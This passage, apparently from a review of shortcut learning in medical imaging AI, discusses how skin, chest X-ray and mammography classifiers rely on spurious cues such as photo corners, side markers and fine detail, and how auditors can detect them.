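In one example, two networks with the same AUC of 0.85 classified a melanoma differently. One identified it correctly with 0.999 confidence. The other classified it as a harmless mole with 0.996 confidence, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, which usually come from the instrument's round field of view.

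A dermatologist can easily see and dismiss the corners, which Young and colleagues noticed by looking at the maps. They did not test whether painting over the corners changed the model's answer. As with the planted hospital tags, the model may not use a feature that the map highlights, so the corners are strongly suspected but not established as a cause. Young and colleagues also found that most maps were too coarse to show anything clinically meaningful. On one mole, the Grad-CAM map covered almost the whole lesion.

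At least 25 of the 30 networks mislabelled the same 17 test images. Three primary care doctors labelled these images and got 4, 5 and 6 right, fewer than the 8 or 9 expected from guessing. Because there were only two possible labels, a doctor who mislabelled an image gave the same answer as the networks that mislabelled it. A reviewer like these doctors would therefore have approved most of the errors, and could have been misled without the corners.

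*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work on a skin cancer classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The classifier had learned to associate surgeons' skin markings with melanoma, and its false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test. Doctors draw these marks themselves, so they would easily notice them in the photographs.

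### Recorded race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race using chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston, at Stanford and at Emory University in Atlanta. Nobody has identified the cue the networks use. The table shows the AUC for identifying Black patients.

| Trained on | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Emory |
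|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (53,073 patients) | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| Stanford (65,400 patients) | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory (90,518 patients) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

The networks that predicted race performed almost as well at outside hospitals, unlike the COVID-19 networks. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck, though less accurately from some of these.

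The researchers tested whether other differences between patients could explain the result. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diseases gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. However, training on X-rays with the same distribution of diseases in each group gave an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which may account for part of the drop.

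They also degraded the images in several ways. A high-pass filter removes gradual changes in brightness and keeps fine detail. Networks trained on heavily filtered images still predicted race well, although the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. The networks still performed slightly above chance when the images were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

Information about race was also spread across the X-ray. In *Reading Race*, the study's preprint, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on one-ninth of each X-ray at a time. The networks distinguished White patients from the others with an AUC of 0.60 for the bottom centre and 0.75 to 0.88 for the other parts. Removing any one-ninth left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Saliency maps showed no region that consistently mattered.

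Gichoya and colleagues say that radiologists widely believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images, but the study reports no experiment in which radiologists tried. The earlier forced-choice results depended heavily on the question asked, so a test might show that radiologists do slightly better than chance, though they would be unlikely to come near 0.98.

Whether the cue is a fault depends on how a classifier uses it, and for most diagnoses a classifier should not rely on a hidden guess about race. The cue predicts reported race even in hospitals the network has never seen, but this does not show that the cue is biological. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category and note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them.

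The study does not show that diagnostic networks rely on cues to a patient's race. In the preprint, the team took a network trained to detect disease, froze its weights, and trained a new last layer to predict race. This gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the network's activations contain information about race, but the original last layer might ignore it. Researchers can test whether a network relies on a side marker by swapping the marker and checking whether the score changes. They can't do the same for race because nobody knows which pixels to swap.

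Gichoya and colleagues go further in their discussion, writing that networks "appear to make use of this capability" and citing separate studies that found unequal accuracy across racial groups. But unequal accuracy could have other causes, and they acknowledge that their own work did not establish any new disparity.

An auditor can still measure whether errors differ by group. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of pneumonias in White patients and 15% in Black patients. A radiologist who disagrees with it on one scan sees a single missed pneumonia and can't tell from it that the miss rates differ. With 400 pneumonia cases from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so an audit would probably detect the 5-point gap. The audit needs records of patients' race, which Gichoya and colleagues recommend including in medical datasets when possible.

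Results from other kinds of images are weaker. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) describes networks that predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound videos and kept their accuracy at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts based on characteristics that commonly differ between racial groups in large populations.

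### Breast images without fine detail

The 2022 study by Makino and colleagues compares radiologists and networks directly, by removing fine detail from mammograms and seeing whose judgement changes. The blur multiplies each spatial frequency *D*, in cycles per millimetre of breast, by

$$M(D) = \exp\left(\frac{-D^2}{2D_0^2}\right),$$

where *D*₀ sets how strong the blur is. At a setting of 0.4 mm, or 2.5 cycles per millimetre, the blur keeps 61% of the strength of detail with that wavelength, 88% for detail twice as coarse and 14% for detail half as coarse. The researchers used eight settings from 0.17 to 4 mm, as well as unblurred images.

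Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and said whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, so that they could not remember an exam from a clearer version. Five copies of a network judged every exam at every level. To fill the gaps in the radiologists' answers, the researchers modelled the probability that reader *r* calls case *n* malignant as

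$$P = \sigma\big(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\big).$$

Here *σ* is the function that turns log odds into a probability, *b* is a baseline for lesion type *g*, *μ* is the effect of the particular case, *γ* is the effect of blur level *s* on that type, and *ν* is the reader's own tendency. If the other terms add up to 1, the probability is 73% when *γ* is 0 and 50% when *γ* is −1.

The effect of blur differed between two kinds of lesion. Blurring microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, made both radiologists and networks worse at separating malignant from other cases. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger, and blurring them had almost no effect on the radiologists' judgements but made the networks worse. When the researchers merged the two kinds, radiologists and networks appeared equally sensitive to blur, so an audit that reported only the merged figure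 would have missed the difference.

Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams, to locate the fine detail the networks used. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these regions harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring only the regions themselves had much less effect.

The evidence on radiologists is limited because the set of 720 exams contained only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. With ten readers and nine levels of blur, each level had about 33 readings of such lesions. If radiologists detect two-thirds of them, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of blur.

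Radiologists didn't need the missing detail to judge soft tissue, though they could probably see much of it, since Makino and colleagues cite earlier work in which blur was visible from 0.4 mm of movement. Only a test on altered images could show that the networks depended on that detail.

It is less clear whether the networks' reliance on fine detail was a fault. The 2020 preprint called the detail in soft tissue cases clearly spurious and suggested that the networks' own cues for microcalcifications might be new signs of disease. The published paper is more cautious and calls the comparison for microcalcifications inconclusive. Networks trained on blurred images separated soft tissue cases about as well as the originals did, so the original networks' dependence on the detail was avoidable. That dependence matters in practice because mammograms can blur when a patient moves. Showing that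 the detail had no connection with cancer would take evidence from biology or from other hospitals.

### What data from other hospitals can reveal

Testing a model at another hospital can reveal shortcuts because some cues change from place to place while the disease does not, but it misses any shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even at new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could rely on either and still do well on outside data. They conclude that good results on outside data are not enough to rule out shortcuts.

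Bedside X-rays are a plausible example. Staff often take them with the patient lying down because the patient is too ill to stand. If two hospitals do this, a classifier that detects bedside X-rays will find many severely ill patients in both, but it will miss those who walked into the clinic.

A drop at a new hospital is also only a warning. The new patients may be harder to diagnose, or the staff may label disease differently, and the auditor has to rule these out as DeGrave and colleagues did. The cases call for different tests:

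| Cue | Could an expert see it? | Would outside data expose it? | More specific test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side markers on X-rays | Yes | Yes, if marker styles differ | Swap the markers |
| Dark corners of skin photographs | Yes | Only if the new instruments leave different corners | Paint over the corners |
| Fine detail away from a breast lesion | Probably, but experts do not use it | Unknown | Blur the image |
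| Recorded race in an X-ray | Apparently not | No, because the cue works at other hospitals | Compare errors between groups |

Experts can name the markers and the corners, and an auditor can then check their effect directly. Looking at more images would not expose the race cue. Experts can help with that cue only by deciding which patient groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

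### Later tools and cases

More recent work looks for such cues before a model reaches a hospital. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks called "detectives", each of which tests for a particular property, such as sharpness. If a detective can tell the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The method revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used public collection, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. One of those three came from the Spanish source that DeGrave and colleagues also used. This is consistent with their earlier result, because they had paired the Spanish positives with negatives from another collection, and because the method can miss shortcuts based on properties it doesn't test for.

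*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes AutoQC, which checks large collections and picks out images for people to review. This is a sensible use of experts, because they judge only the suspicious images among thousands. The paper identifies shortcuts as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable X-ray or scan models for COVID-19, and it warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

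Newer cases resemble the older ones. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) reports that changing the frame around the lungs shifts both a classifier's predictions and its attention maps. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in a network's activations, cites models that used a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the drain is informative but appears only once treatment has begun. A model that relies on it will do worst on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *SHORTKIT-ML* also warns that large pretrained models can pass a shortcut on to every diagnostic tool built from them.

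Reviewers of medical imaging models often start with a heat map. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts among the things these maps highlight, and notes that the maps rarely distinguish what causes a prediction from what merely accompanies it. A map that happens to match a doctor's intuition may be more dangerous than one that doesn't, because it gives the doctor no reason to look further.

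### How common such faults are

These cases show that the faults can occur, but not how often. Researchers investigate models they already suspect, and a paper about a classifier that reads an "L" on an X-ray is more likely to attract attention than one about a classifier that works as intended. DeGrave and colleagues chose data with nearly the worst possible confounding because others had trained models on such data. Young and colleagues warn that their small dataset made spurious cues more likely.

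The same cases reappear in later reviews. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), for example, describes COVID-19 models that exploited text fonts, chest drains and the patient's position. Repeated accounts of one group of models should not count as separate evidence about products now in use.

A better estimate would need a random sample of the systems that hospitals use, with every system given the same tests and all results published. If 12 of 60 systems failed, the share of faulty systems would probably lie between 12% and 32%. If none failed, the share could still be as high as 5%. In either case, the estimate would cover only the faults tested for.

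Lack of access is the main obstacle to outside audits. Young and colleagues say that privacy restrictions usually keep outsiders from seeing the data and final weights of medical networks. In 2021, Banerjee and colleagues found that public regulatory documents for systems approved in the United States did not report results for relevant groups of patients. Without the data and weights or these results, an outside auditor cannot tell whether a system with a good overall score fails for one group.
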